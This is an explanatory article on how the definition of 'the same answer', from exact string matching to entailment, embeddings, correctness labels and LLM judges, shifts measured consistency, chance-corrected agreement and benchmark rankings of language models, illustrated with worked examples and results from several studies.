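# How the definition of "the same answer" changes measured consistency, values and truthfulness in language models

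## How two answers come to count as the same

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, or even when the wording stays the same, because most systems pick each word partly at random. Researchers call the steadiness of a model's answers its consistency. Shifting answers to a factual question suggest that the model is guessing, while some people take steady answers to moral or political questions as a sign that it has values of its own.

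Every such measurement depends on an earlier choice about what counts as "the same" answer. For six short answers to one easy question, that choice alone can move the score from 7% to 100%.

### Two decisions behind one score

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines consistency as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes in ways that preserve its meaning. Measuring this requires first deciding which prompts count as the same question and which outputs count as the same answer.

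Their own experiment needed both decisions. They collected fill-in-the-blank sentences that state one fact in different words, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", each followed by a blank. A paraphrase set is a group of such prompts that a study treats as one question. A model that fills the first blank with NBC and the second with ABC fails. A model that gives someone's birthplace once as a city and once as the country around it passes under the written definition, because Elazar and colleagues hold that those two answers do not contradict each other. Their procedure is stricter, because the model has to choose from a fixed list of candidates for each kind of fact and must choose the same one every time to count as consistent.

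Studies differ in whether their results depend more on how they compare answers or on which prompts they treat as the same question. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Evaluating Consistencies in LLM responses through a Semantic Clustering of Question Answering*, gave a model an identical prompt five times, so the question was clearly the same and the result depended on how they compared the answers. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) instead varies the wording and has the model always choose its single most probable next word, which removes random sampling but leaves open whether the reworded prompts ask the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that if nobody has checked the reworded prompts, a changed answer may come from the model or from a change in the question's meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are near-equivalents at best.

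Rerunning the unchanged prompt gives a useful baseline. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, reports five identical runs over 100 samples per model, in which the verdicts overlapped 89.8% of the time. Roughly a tenth of the possible agreement was therefore missing even with identical wording, and without such a baseline, researchers will attribute some of that loss to paraphrasing. There is no settled practice here, and Kumar and Mishra's survey of the wider field, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), found its evaluation fragmented and without shared metrics.

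The same two decisions give "belief" and "value" meanings that a test can check. A model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it keeps giving that answer when the wording, sampling or format of the question changes. It values honesty over kindness if its choices keep favouring honesty under the same kinds of change. These definitions don't require the model to have an inner life or its beliefs to be true, and Elazar and colleagues measure correctness as a separate property. But whether a model has a belief or value in this sense depends on the two decisions, so changing what counts as the same answer can add or remove a belief even if every output stays the same.

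### Groups, and tests that merge more or less

A sameness test is the procedure a study uses to decide whether two outputs are the same answer. In the simplest case, the test is an equivalence relation. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) defines this relation for texts by three conditions: every text is the same as itself; if one text is the same as another, the second is the same as the first; and two texts that are each the same as a third are the same as each other. Such a relation sorts texts into groups that never overlap, and any sorting into such groups defines an equivalence relation. Liu lets users choose whichever equivalence relation suits their needs.

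One test is coarser than another, and the other finer, if it counts as the same every pair of answers that the other does, plus some more. The finest possible test requires identical text, and the coarsest counts all answers as the same. For many pairs of tests, neither is coarser. For example, "has the same number of words" and "names the same city" can't be ranked this way, because two answers of the same length can name different cities, and two answers of different lengths can name the same one.

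Exact match is one of the stricter definitions. It counts two answers as the same only if their text is identical, usually after removing case and punctuation. Bidirectional entailment counts two answers as the same if each follows from the other. In Liu's example, "Water is vital to human survival" and "Humans must have water to survive" count as the same answer. Researchers usually test for entailment with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to label whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Lee and Kim ran their model twice on every pair, once in each direction.

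Embedding similarity gives a degree of sameness instead of a yes or no. A separate model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and the closeness of two lists is used to estimate how close the answers are in meaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) applied this to 42 models, with twenty responses per prompt. Similarity averaged 0.821 among responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and responses to its paraphrases. To group the answers, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, which determines whether 0.781 counts as "the same". Even with a cut-off, answer A may match B and B may match C without A matching C, so the matches don't necessarily form an equivalence relation.

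Other tests count two answers as the same if they fall into the same category, even if their wording differs. A correctness label marks an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so all wrong answers to a question count as the same. *RoParQ* (2025) computes its consistency score from the spread of a model's accuracy across paraphrases of multiple-choice questions, so switching from one wrong option to another does not lower a model's score. For contested questions, a stance label records only whether an answer is supportive, opposed or neutral. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer matches another answer, a reference or a category, can replace nearly any of these tests. Its verdicts are somewhat random, and Liu models them with one probability of a "same" verdict for answers that truly match and another for answers that do not.

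### Two formulas and six answers

With a test in place, the simplest score is pairwise agreement: the share of pairs of answers that the test counts as the same. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, wrote it in a form that leaves the test open. For $n$ answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$,

$$A = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

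where $f$ is 1 if the test counts the two answers as the same and 0 if not. The sum visits each pair twice, once in each order, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ distinct pairs. Put exact match in for $f$ and the formula gives back the measure that Elazar and colleagues used.

Raj and colleagues put reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, to OpenAI's GPT-3. They then rescored the same answers using other agreement functions, some of them graded. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-3's consistency was 30.4 by word overlap, 42.5 by entailment, 62.2 by a paraphrase detector and 92.3 by BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings. The four figures differ because the functions differ, not because GPT-3 is long out of date.

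The second score works on groups instead of pairs. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the entropy of the groups is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

measured in bits. It is zero when all the answers fall in one group and reaches $\log_2 n$ when every answer has a group to itself. Liu prefers it to the more familiar variance because variance needs a mean, and a handful of sentences has no obvious mean. (When the groups are groups of equal meaning, the quantity is called semantic entropy.)

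Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" six times: "Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra, in the ACT" (the Australian Capital Territory), "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The six answers form 15 pairs.

| Sameness test | Group sizes | Pairs counted as the same | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 7% | 2.25 |
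| Two-way entailment, read strictly | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 20% | 1.79 |
| Same city | 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 40% | 1.25 |
| Same correctness label | 4, 2 | 7 | 47% | 0.92 |
| Names an Australian city | 6 | 15 | 100% | 0 |

Strict entailment doesn't match the ACT answer with any other, because it implies that the capital is Canberra, but plain "Canberra" implies nothing about a territory. Giving credit for entailment in one direction would produce an intermediate score of 30%, or 9 of the 30 ordered pairs. The correctness label adds the pair of Sydney and Melbourne, so the score counts these answers as agreeing even though two people who received them would disagree about the capital of Australia.

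The choice of summary statistic also matters a little. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* uses the share of answers that fall in the largest group, which gives 33%, 50%, 67%, 67% and 100% going down the table. Merging Sydney with Melbourne doesn't change this share, because the Canberra group is the largest either way.

Every row of the table measures something accurately. The third row shows that the model named Canberra four times out of six, and the last shows that it always named an Australian city. As the test gets coarser, the score rises, but the belief it supports becomes less specific.

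### Why the scores move in one direction

Agreement rises down the table as the tests get coarser. For any set of answers, switching to a coarser test cannot lower pairwise agreement. Every pair that counts as the same under the finer test also counts as the same under the coarser one, so $f$ can change from 0 to 1 for some pairs but never from 1 to 0. The sum therefore cannot fall, and the number of pairs stays the same.

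For entropy, notice that a coarser grouping always comes from a finer one by merging whole groups, and that the merging can go one step at a time. Take two groups with shares $p$ and $q$. Apart they contribute $-p\log_2 p - q\log_2 q$ to the total, and together they contribute $-(p+q)\log_2(p+q)$. The difference is a loss of

$$p \log_2 \frac{p+q}{p} + q \log_2 \frac{p+q}{q}$$

Both fractions are greater than 1, so both logarithms are positive and every merger lowers entropy. Sydney and Melbourne each have a share of one sixth, so merging them removes 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of a bit, lowering entropy from 1.25 to 0.92 bits.

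The argument applies only when one test is coarser than the other. It could not have predicted the order of the four GPT-3 figures, because a paraphrase detector and an entailment model can each merge pairs that the other separates. It also applies to one set of answers at a time, so it doesn't predict which of two models will score higher. Suppose one model answers "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", and another answers "Canberra", "Canberra" and "Sydney". When answers are compared by city, the first model has 0% agreement and the second has 33%. When they are compared by correctness, which is the coarser test, the first model's agreement rises to 100% because all its answers are wrong, while the second's stays at 33%, so the ranking reverses.

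Coarser tests of sameness raise consistency scores, and larger paraphrase sets can lower one family of them. Some studies report the share of questions that a model answers identically under every wording. Adding a wording can introduce a differing answer but cannot remove one already there, so this share can only fall or stay level as the set grows. Elazar and colleagues report a related score, which counts a fact only if the model gets it right under every wording. The language model BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right with one standard wording and 29.5% right with all of them. The sets ranged from 2 to 20 wordings, so the test was much stricter for some kinds of fact than for others.

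How steep the fall is depends on the model. As a rough illustration, if a model independently gives its usual answer to each wording with probability 0.95, it gives that answer to both of two wordings about 90% of the time and to all of ten about 60% of the time. Its expected pairwise agreement stays near 90%. Pairwise agreement can even rise as answers are added. A seventh answer of "Canberra" would raise the same-city figure from 6 of 15 pairs to 10 of 21.

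The gap between the two kinds of score also appears with human raters. Warrens (2012), in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*, reanalyses an old data set in which three pathologists sorted 118 tissue slides into five categories. Two pathologists agreed on 57% of the slides on average, while all three agreed on 40%. The same judgements can therefore be reported as 57% or 40% consistent, depending on whether agreement is measured between pairs or across all three raters.

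### Agreement by chance

Answers to two wordings of a question can often match by chance. Two coins tossed together, for example, match about half the time though neither affects the other, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Chance matches are more common when one answer is much more frequent than the others. A model that is right on 95% of questions under each wording would receive the same correctness label on about 90% of them even if its errors under the two wordings were unrelated.

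The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. To find $p_e$, take each category, multiply the share of items that the first rater put there by the share that the second put there, and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for worse. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters.

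Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the labels are. Kowalska and colleagues describe two examiners who each judged the left eyes of 60 dogs fit or unfit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But nearly every verdict was "fit", so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the same 53 agreements split almost evenly between "fit" and "unfit", kappa rose to 0.77.

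Studies of language models often have lopsided labels, which can make raw and chance-corrected agreement differ widely. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both figures for this reason, since in some settings nearly every refusal label is "no". In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), where a panel of models labelled arguments, the genres in which one label dominated had the highest raw agreement but the largest drop after correction. Raw agreement is the rate at which a user would see the same label twice, while kappa measures the agreement that the label frequencies do not already explain, so neither is the single correct figure. Kappa also needs categories that recur across questions, as stances and correctness labels do. It corrects little for open answers, because few other questions have "Canberra" as their answer.

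Correcting for chance only partly stops coarse tests from inflating scores. Merging categories raises both the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can rise or fall. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, gives the example of 200 pairs of parents who each chose one of three descriptions for their oldest child. The parents agreed in 70% of cases, for a kappa of 0.492. Merging the first two descriptions raises agreement to 82% but lowers kappa to 0.308. Merging the last two raises agreement to 78% and kappa to 0.560. Warrens proves that with three or more categories, except in trivial tables, there is always one merger that raises kappa and another that lowers it. A merger raises kappa when the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is higher between the two merged categories than across the whole table.

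The change in kappa when categories are merged helps show which categories raters confuse, but it is a poor reason to adopt the merged scale. Warrens warns that a merged scale may be more reliable but no longer appear to measure what it was meant to measure. On a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, one sequence of mergers raises kappa from 0.182 to 0.406, and another lowers it to −0.282.

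Researchers therefore cannot use consistency, whether or not it is corrected for chance, to choose the test for whether two answers are the same. If they chose the test with the highest raw agreement, they would always pick the one that merges everything, which gives 100% agreement and zero entropy for any model on any question. Kappa gives that test no score, because with a single category both $p_o$ and $p_e$ equal 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. A model can also be perfectly consistent by never varying its answer. Elazar and colleagues scored a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, and it was 100% consistent but right 23% of the time.

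The reason for choosing a particular test of sameness has to come from outside the score it produces. It can come from how someone will use the answer. A quiz marker can treat Sydney and Melbourne as the same answer to a question about Australia's capital, since both are wrong, but the difference matters a lot to a traveller booking a flight to the capital. The reason can also come from what people judge to be the same answer. Raj and colleagues had three volunteers judge 903 pairs of answers and compared those judgements with their automatic scores. Entailment matched the human judgements most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.32 for word overlap.

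## The view that strict matching creates most measured inconsistency

Exact match is a poor test of sameness if people's judgements set the standard, and much of the early evidence that models are inconsistent came from exact match or something close to it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) take this criticism furthest in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They argue that current models mostly give the same answer however the prompt is worded, and that researchers have mistaken the effects of rigid scoring for instability in the models.

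*Hallucinations Live in Variance* still uses the strict matching that Hua and colleagues object to. It defines agreement as equality of responses and attributes any variation that remains without random sampling to the model's internal workings. If Hua and colleagues are right, some of that variation may only be differences in phrasing.

### From identical words to equivalent meaning

Elazar and colleagues collected 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact. Their most consistent model, BERT-large, filled in the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of patterns, a result they called poor. Checking whether answers were identical was workable there because every answer was a single item from a fixed vocabulary. This method fails once a model writes freely. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I love cats"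 and "felines are my favorite", which share no words and would count as a disagreement.

That study extended Raj and colleagues' 2022 comparison of sameness tests, again using three volunteers as the human standard. The table lists the earlier GPT-3 scores beside those for a later version, text-davinci-003, and adds each test's rank correlation with the volunteers' judgments.

| Sameness test | GPT-3, 2022 study | text-davinci-003, 2023 study | Correlation with people, 2022 | Correlation with people, 2023 |
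|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 30.4 | 15.6 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Entailment | 42.5 | 35.5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrase detector | 62.2 | 53.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | 92.3 | not used | 0.54 | not used |

(The two model columns are not comparable with each other, because the 2023 study deliberately used more varied rewordings.)

Word overlap gives the lowest consistency in both studies and matches people's judgements far less well than the tests of meaning do. This is good evidence that lexical tests understate consistency in free text. It is harder to tell by how much, because a rank correlation compares only the order of scores. A test could order pairs of answers exactly as people do and still score all of them 30 points too low.

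BERTScore hardly distinguishes one model from another. In the 2022 study, every model scored between 85.6 and 92.3, including a tiny one whose randomly sampled answers had an entailment score of 5.2. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) similarly reports that four models' answers had over 99% embedding similarity to reference summaries but under 8% word overlap. It also notes that two texts can be this similar without either following from the other. GPT-3's score of 92.3 is therefore weak evidence that the model was consistent.

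Elazar and colleagues' written definition requires only that answers not contradict each other, which allows a more generous reading of the GPT-3 answers without BERTScore. The answers' contradiction score was only 11.3, so by that standard GPT-3 was close to 89% consistent. But two answers on unrelated points don't contradict each other either, and the contradiction score correlated only weakly with the volunteers' judgements (−0.28).

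The measure that correlated best with people's judgments still shows a lot of inconsistency. In the 2023 study, this was semantic entropy (correlation 0.83), calculated after a language model grouped the answers by meaning. Text-davinci-003 averaged 1.4 bits over four answers, out of a maximum of 2. For comparison, the entropy is 1.5 bits when two of the four answers mean the same thing and the other two each mean something different.

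In 2023, Raj and colleagues showed text-davinci-003 a list of its own earlier answers and had it choose among them. Its consistency score rose from 15.6 to 81.3 when measured by word overlap, and from 35.5 to 84.4 when measured by entailment. The list supplied the wording, so the gap between the two tests shrank from 20 points to 3, as one would expect if phrasing had caused most of that gap. But the score also rose by 49 points under the same entailment test, so most of this model's inconsistency was in what the answers asserted.

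### Twelve templates and two ways of scoring

Hua and colleagues tested seven newer models on six benchmarks. Four of the models were small and open (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice tests, mostly of science. NarrativeQA has questions about stories, MATH has mathematics problems, and SimpleQA has short factual questions without answer options.

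For each benchmark, the researchers prepared 12 prompt templates, using GPT-4o to reword the originals. One multiple-choice template tells the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. Another numbers the options from 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". The models answered without random sampling.

Hua and colleagues then scored the models in two ways. The older scoring varied by benchmark:

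- On multiple choice, it compared how probable the model found each option and took the most probable one as the answer.
- On NarrativeQA, it measured word overlap with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned half marks against "50 years".
- On MATH, a program extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the correct one.

SimpleQA has no such scorer. In the newer scoring, an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question and compared the model's written answer with the reference answer to determine whether they matched.

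The largest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With the older scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 with the judge.

The researchers also measured how consistent the models' ranking was across templates by averaging the rank correlation over every pair of templates. The average is 1 if the order never changes. The table compares the two scorings for the same models. Its last column comes from a separate check, in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

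| Benchmark | Rank correlation, older scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness label under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.959 | 0.965 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

(For NarrativeQA under the older scoring, the paper gives 0.59 in its table and 0.40 in its text.)

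The MATH results are the best argument in the paper. The older MATH scorer is a fixed program that already counts equal expressions as the same answer when they are written differently, and replacing it with a language-model judge barely changed the results. We would expect this if the instability elsewhere comes from scorers that miss equivalent answers. It also means that a fixed program can fix the problem, as long as someone can specify which answers are equivalent for the task.

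Hua and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the judge's peculiarities by rescoring ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The rank correlation across all seven models was nearly the same, 0.96 against 0.95. The students' majority verdicts also closely matched the original judge's, with a kappa of 0.92 over all the benchmarks combined. Two older models showed the same effect, which suggests that it isn't just a result of newer models being steadier. For Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 when the judge scored the answers, while mean accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56.

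With only four models, one swap between neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 and Ministral averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point, so ordinary variation will sometimes reverse their order. A correlation of 0.92 is therefore high. The paper also gives figures that include the three commercial models, which raise the correlation on GPQA from 0.50 to 0.90. Comparing those figures with the older scoring unfairly favours the judge, because the older scoring covered only the four open models on these benchmarks. Adding clearly stronger models fixes part of the order under any template, without making any model's answers steadier.

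### What changed besides the matching rule

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the switch to a judge changed both the output being scored and the rule for matching answers. The older scoring used only the probabilities of the options, whereas the judge used text that the model had written. A fall in standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.005 therefore reflects both changes.

Gemma-2's lowest score, 0.25, is what guessing achieves on four-option questions, so under at least one template the option probabilities probably carried almost no information about the answer the model would have written. This could happen if a template leads the model to begin "I have chosen option". No option label is then a likely first word, and comparing the labels' small probabilities may reflect little more than a bias towards one label.

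Earlier work supports this explanation. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six models 414 opinion questions and compared the option with the highest first-word probability with the option in the written answer. For Llama-2-7B, the two differed on as many as 66% of questions, partly because the written answer was often a refusal. When the prompt included the sample answer "Answer: C", the first-word method recorded C as Llama-2-70B's choice about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

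Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, come closer to isolating the effect. They shuffled the options of exam questions and computed the entropy of the model's choices, treating two answers as the same if they gave the same option. They applied this rule whether they read the choices from the model's probabilities or from its text. Reading the text instead of the probabilities lowered entropy from 1.04 to 0.68 bits for Llama-2-7B and from 0.87 to 0.56 for Gemma-7B, so roughly a third of the measured inconsistency in those two models went away without loosening the sameness test. For Mistral-7B, whose probabilities and written answers disagreed on only 10% of questions, entropy was 0.52 either way.

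So a researcher with unstable multiple-choice results should first switch from probabilities to written answers. Matching still matters then, because each written answer has to be matched to an option. In *My Answer is C*, simple string matching identified the option correctly 55% of the time, while a small model trained for the task was correct 99% of the time. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared pattern matching, an LLM judge and human marking on 1,200 answers, and gives the comparison as its reason for using a judge. LLM judges are themselves sensitive to how their prompt is worded, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found no wording that did best across data sets.

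This leaves NarrativeQA and MATH as the two benchmarks on which Hua and colleagues changed only the way of comparing written answers. MATH shows no effect, for the good reason already given. NarrativeQA shows a large one and is a fair win for the view, although it is also where the judge and the students agreed least, with a kappa of 0.67. (The students agreed with one another about as poorly, at 0.69, so short answers about stories may just be hard to mark.)

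### How much disagreement is left

For the facts that Elazar and colleagues tested, strict matching seems to explain only a small part of the inconsistency. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found that for 12 of the 30 kinds of fact they used, the list of permitted answers contained overlapping items that need not contradict each other, such as Glasgow and Scotland for a birthplace. BERT-large had 51% pairwise agreement on those 12 kinds and 67% on the 18 without overlap. For LLaMA-65B, a much larger model, the figures were 67% and 74%.

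By a rough calculation, BERT-large's average would have risen from about 61% to 67% if it had done as well on the 12 overlapping kinds as on the other 18, which would remove around a sixth of its measured inconsistency. For LLaMA-65B, the same calculation removes about a tenth. The calculation compares different facts rather than rescoring the same answers, so the gap may have other causes and the estimate could be too high or too low. Still, a third of BERT-large's pairs disagreed even where no permitted answers overlapped. BERT-large also gave answers that no reasonable test of meaning would treat as the same. Elazar and colleagues report that it completed three sentences about the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, with Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg.

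The students' marks also limit the claim about newer models. Hua and colleagues cite them as proof that correctness hardly varies with the template, which is fair for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, where 88% of questions got the same label all 12 times. For Gemma-2 on GPQA, the share was 52%. On nearly half of those questions, changing the instructions or the labelling of the options changed whether the answer was right, as judged by human readers who had no trouble recognising a paraphrase. Even the 88% may overstate how steady the answers were, because different wrong answers get the same label.

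These marks are compatible with the tiny standard deviations. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions the same way under every template and in effect tosses a coin on the other 100. The number of coin tosses that come out right has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 5$, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.005. That is Gemma-2's figure on ARC-Challenge, where the students found that correctness changed with the template on 14% of questions. MATH makes the same point about rankings. The models kept almost exactly the same order across templates, yet GPT-4.1-mini switched between right and wrong on 32% of the questions that the students marked. (The MATH templates also changed the worked examples in the prompt, which may have caused some of the switching.)

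Hua and colleagues have therefore shown that older scoring methods greatly exaggerated how much benchmark scores and rankings depend on the template. Their templates left the wording of the question unchanged, so their evidence does not cover rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* finds that rewording questions changes overall accuracy only modestly, while individual questions flip between right and wrong at rates reaching more than 23%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that models choose at least two different options on 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions when the questions are reworded.

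## The view that averages and broad labels hide real inconsistency

Because a benchmark score is an average, it can stay the same while a model's answers change. If a new wording makes a model miss twenty questions it used to get right and correctly answer twenty it used to miss, its accuracy does not change. Some researchers conclude that the usual scores make models look more consistent than they are. They also distrust the correctness label, because an answer can change while its label stays the same. These researchers worry that tests of sameness are too coarse, whereas Hua and colleagues blame tests that are too strict.

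### Equal scores from different answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and scores 70% on each.

| | Right under wording B | Wrong under wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under wording A | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong under wording A | 20 | 10 |

The model is right under at least one wording on 90 questions and right under both on 50. The other 40 change label between the wordings.

If $L$ is the share of questions lost in going from A to B and $G$ the share gained, then

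$$\text{change in accuracy} = G - L, \qquad \text{share that changes label} = G + L$$

The change in accuracy is at most the share of questions that change label, and it can be far smaller. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves the same bound for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. If a model scores 70% under both wordings, anywhere from 0% to 60% of the questions could have changed label. About 42% would change if the model's errors under the two wordings were unrelated, and the model in the table is barely more consistent than that.

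On a large benchmark, gains and losses tend to cancel, which is probably how Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed almost constant across templates.

### Thirteen models on reworded questions

*Same Question, Different Answers*, by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, follows individual questions in this way for 13 models. Nine are open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four are OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The questions come from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school-level mathematics word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems).

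GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, and the researchers kept the rewordings that passed automatic checks of meaning. The models answered every wording with deterministic decoding, always taking the most probable next word. For the two factual benchmarks, the researchers accepted a label of correct, incorrect or not attempted only if at least three of four LLM judges agreed on it. For mathematics, they treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. So rigid answer matching cannot explain much of what they found.

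They report several measures:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose label under the original wording differs from the most common label across the wordings.
- The flip rate runs in two directions. One figure is the share of originally correct questions whose most common label is something else. The other is the share of the remaining questions whose most common label is correct.
- A further measure is the share of paraphrase sets that contain more than one label.
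- Any-wording accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right under at least one wording.
- Every-wording accuracy is the share that it gets right under all of them.

(Other studies use "flip rate" differently. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical image models, a question flips if even one paraphrase changes the yes-or-no answer, which is easier to trigger than a change in the majority.)

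Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels. The highest figures come from small Qwen models. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the 13 models on both factual benchmarks.

| GPT-4.1, all figures in % | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
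|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy over wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Accuracy of the most common label | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Flip rate, correct to other | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Flip rate, other to correct | 7.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Sets with more than one label | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
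| Any-wording accuracy | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Every-wording accuracy | 25.0 | 58.5 | – | – |

(The paper gives two conflicting sets of every-wording figures for the mathematics benchmarks, so the table omits them. The figures for sets with more than one label are probably too low. On TruthfulQA, 21.0% is less than the 27-point gap between any-wording and every-wording accuracy, which is impossible if both count the same wordings. Other tables in the paper imply about 30% there and 39% on SimpleQA.)

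On SimpleQA, the percentages work out to GPT-4.1 losing about 45 correct answers and gaining about 46 across 1,040 questions, a net gain of one. About 54 other answers moved between incorrect and not attempted.

Moves between a wrong answer and no answer matter for the headline figure of 23%, which Faghih and colleagues describe as models alternating between correct and incorrect answers. That description fits the smallest Qwen model on MATH-500, which lost 18 correct answers and gained 12 across 129 questions. It fits the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TruthfulQA less well. That model also had a mismatch rate of 23%, but its accuracy did not change, because it lost 22 correct answers and gained 22. About 45 more of its responses moved between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, where the same model is right about 1% of the time, nearly all of its changes are between a wrong answer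 and no answer. These changes are still inconsistencies, but in whether the model answers.

Larger models were generally more consistent, and letting a model reason at length before answering usually helped too. For the largest Qwen model, reasoning cut the mismatch rate on MATH-500 from 6.2% to 2.1% but raised it on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 20.5%.

### Right once or right every time

GPT-4.1 scored 38% on SimpleQA with the original wording, but it was right under every wording on 25% of questions and under at least one wording on 49%. On TruthfulQA, it was right under every wording on 59% of questions and under at least one on 86%. Accuracy under every wording is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, although it depends on how many wordings the researchers try.

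Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an estimate of what a model knows but does not always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely with free-form answers because there are so many possible wrong ones. This overlooks that an uncertain model usually chooses among a few plausible answers. If a model gave Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne equal probability and effectively chose again under each of nine wordings, it would name Canberra at least once 97% of the time, and any-wording accuracy would then credit it with knowing the capital of Australia even though it was guessing.

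They also tested whether models could recover such knowledge by writing their own rewordings of a question before answering. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but all six also got more wrong. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct and from 39.5% to 68.2% incorrect, because it declined far fewer questions. This is weak evidence of recovered knowledge, since a model that guesses more often will also be right more often.

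### What the correctness label merges

Because a correctness label counts "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as the same answer, the figures in the GPT-4.1 table can understate how often answers change.

Faghih and colleagues scored the same outputs on the mathematics benchmarks a second time by numerical value, which makes it possible to measure the effect. They computed the chance that two wordings drawn at random from a set receive different labels. For GPT-3.5 on MATH-500, it was 0.13 by correctness and 0.35 by value. For Llama-3 8B, it rose from 0.11 to 0.45, so scoring by correctness missed three quarters of the disagreement. For GPT-4.1, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.05, because the model gets about 90% of these problems right and so has few wrong answers that scoring by correctness would group together.

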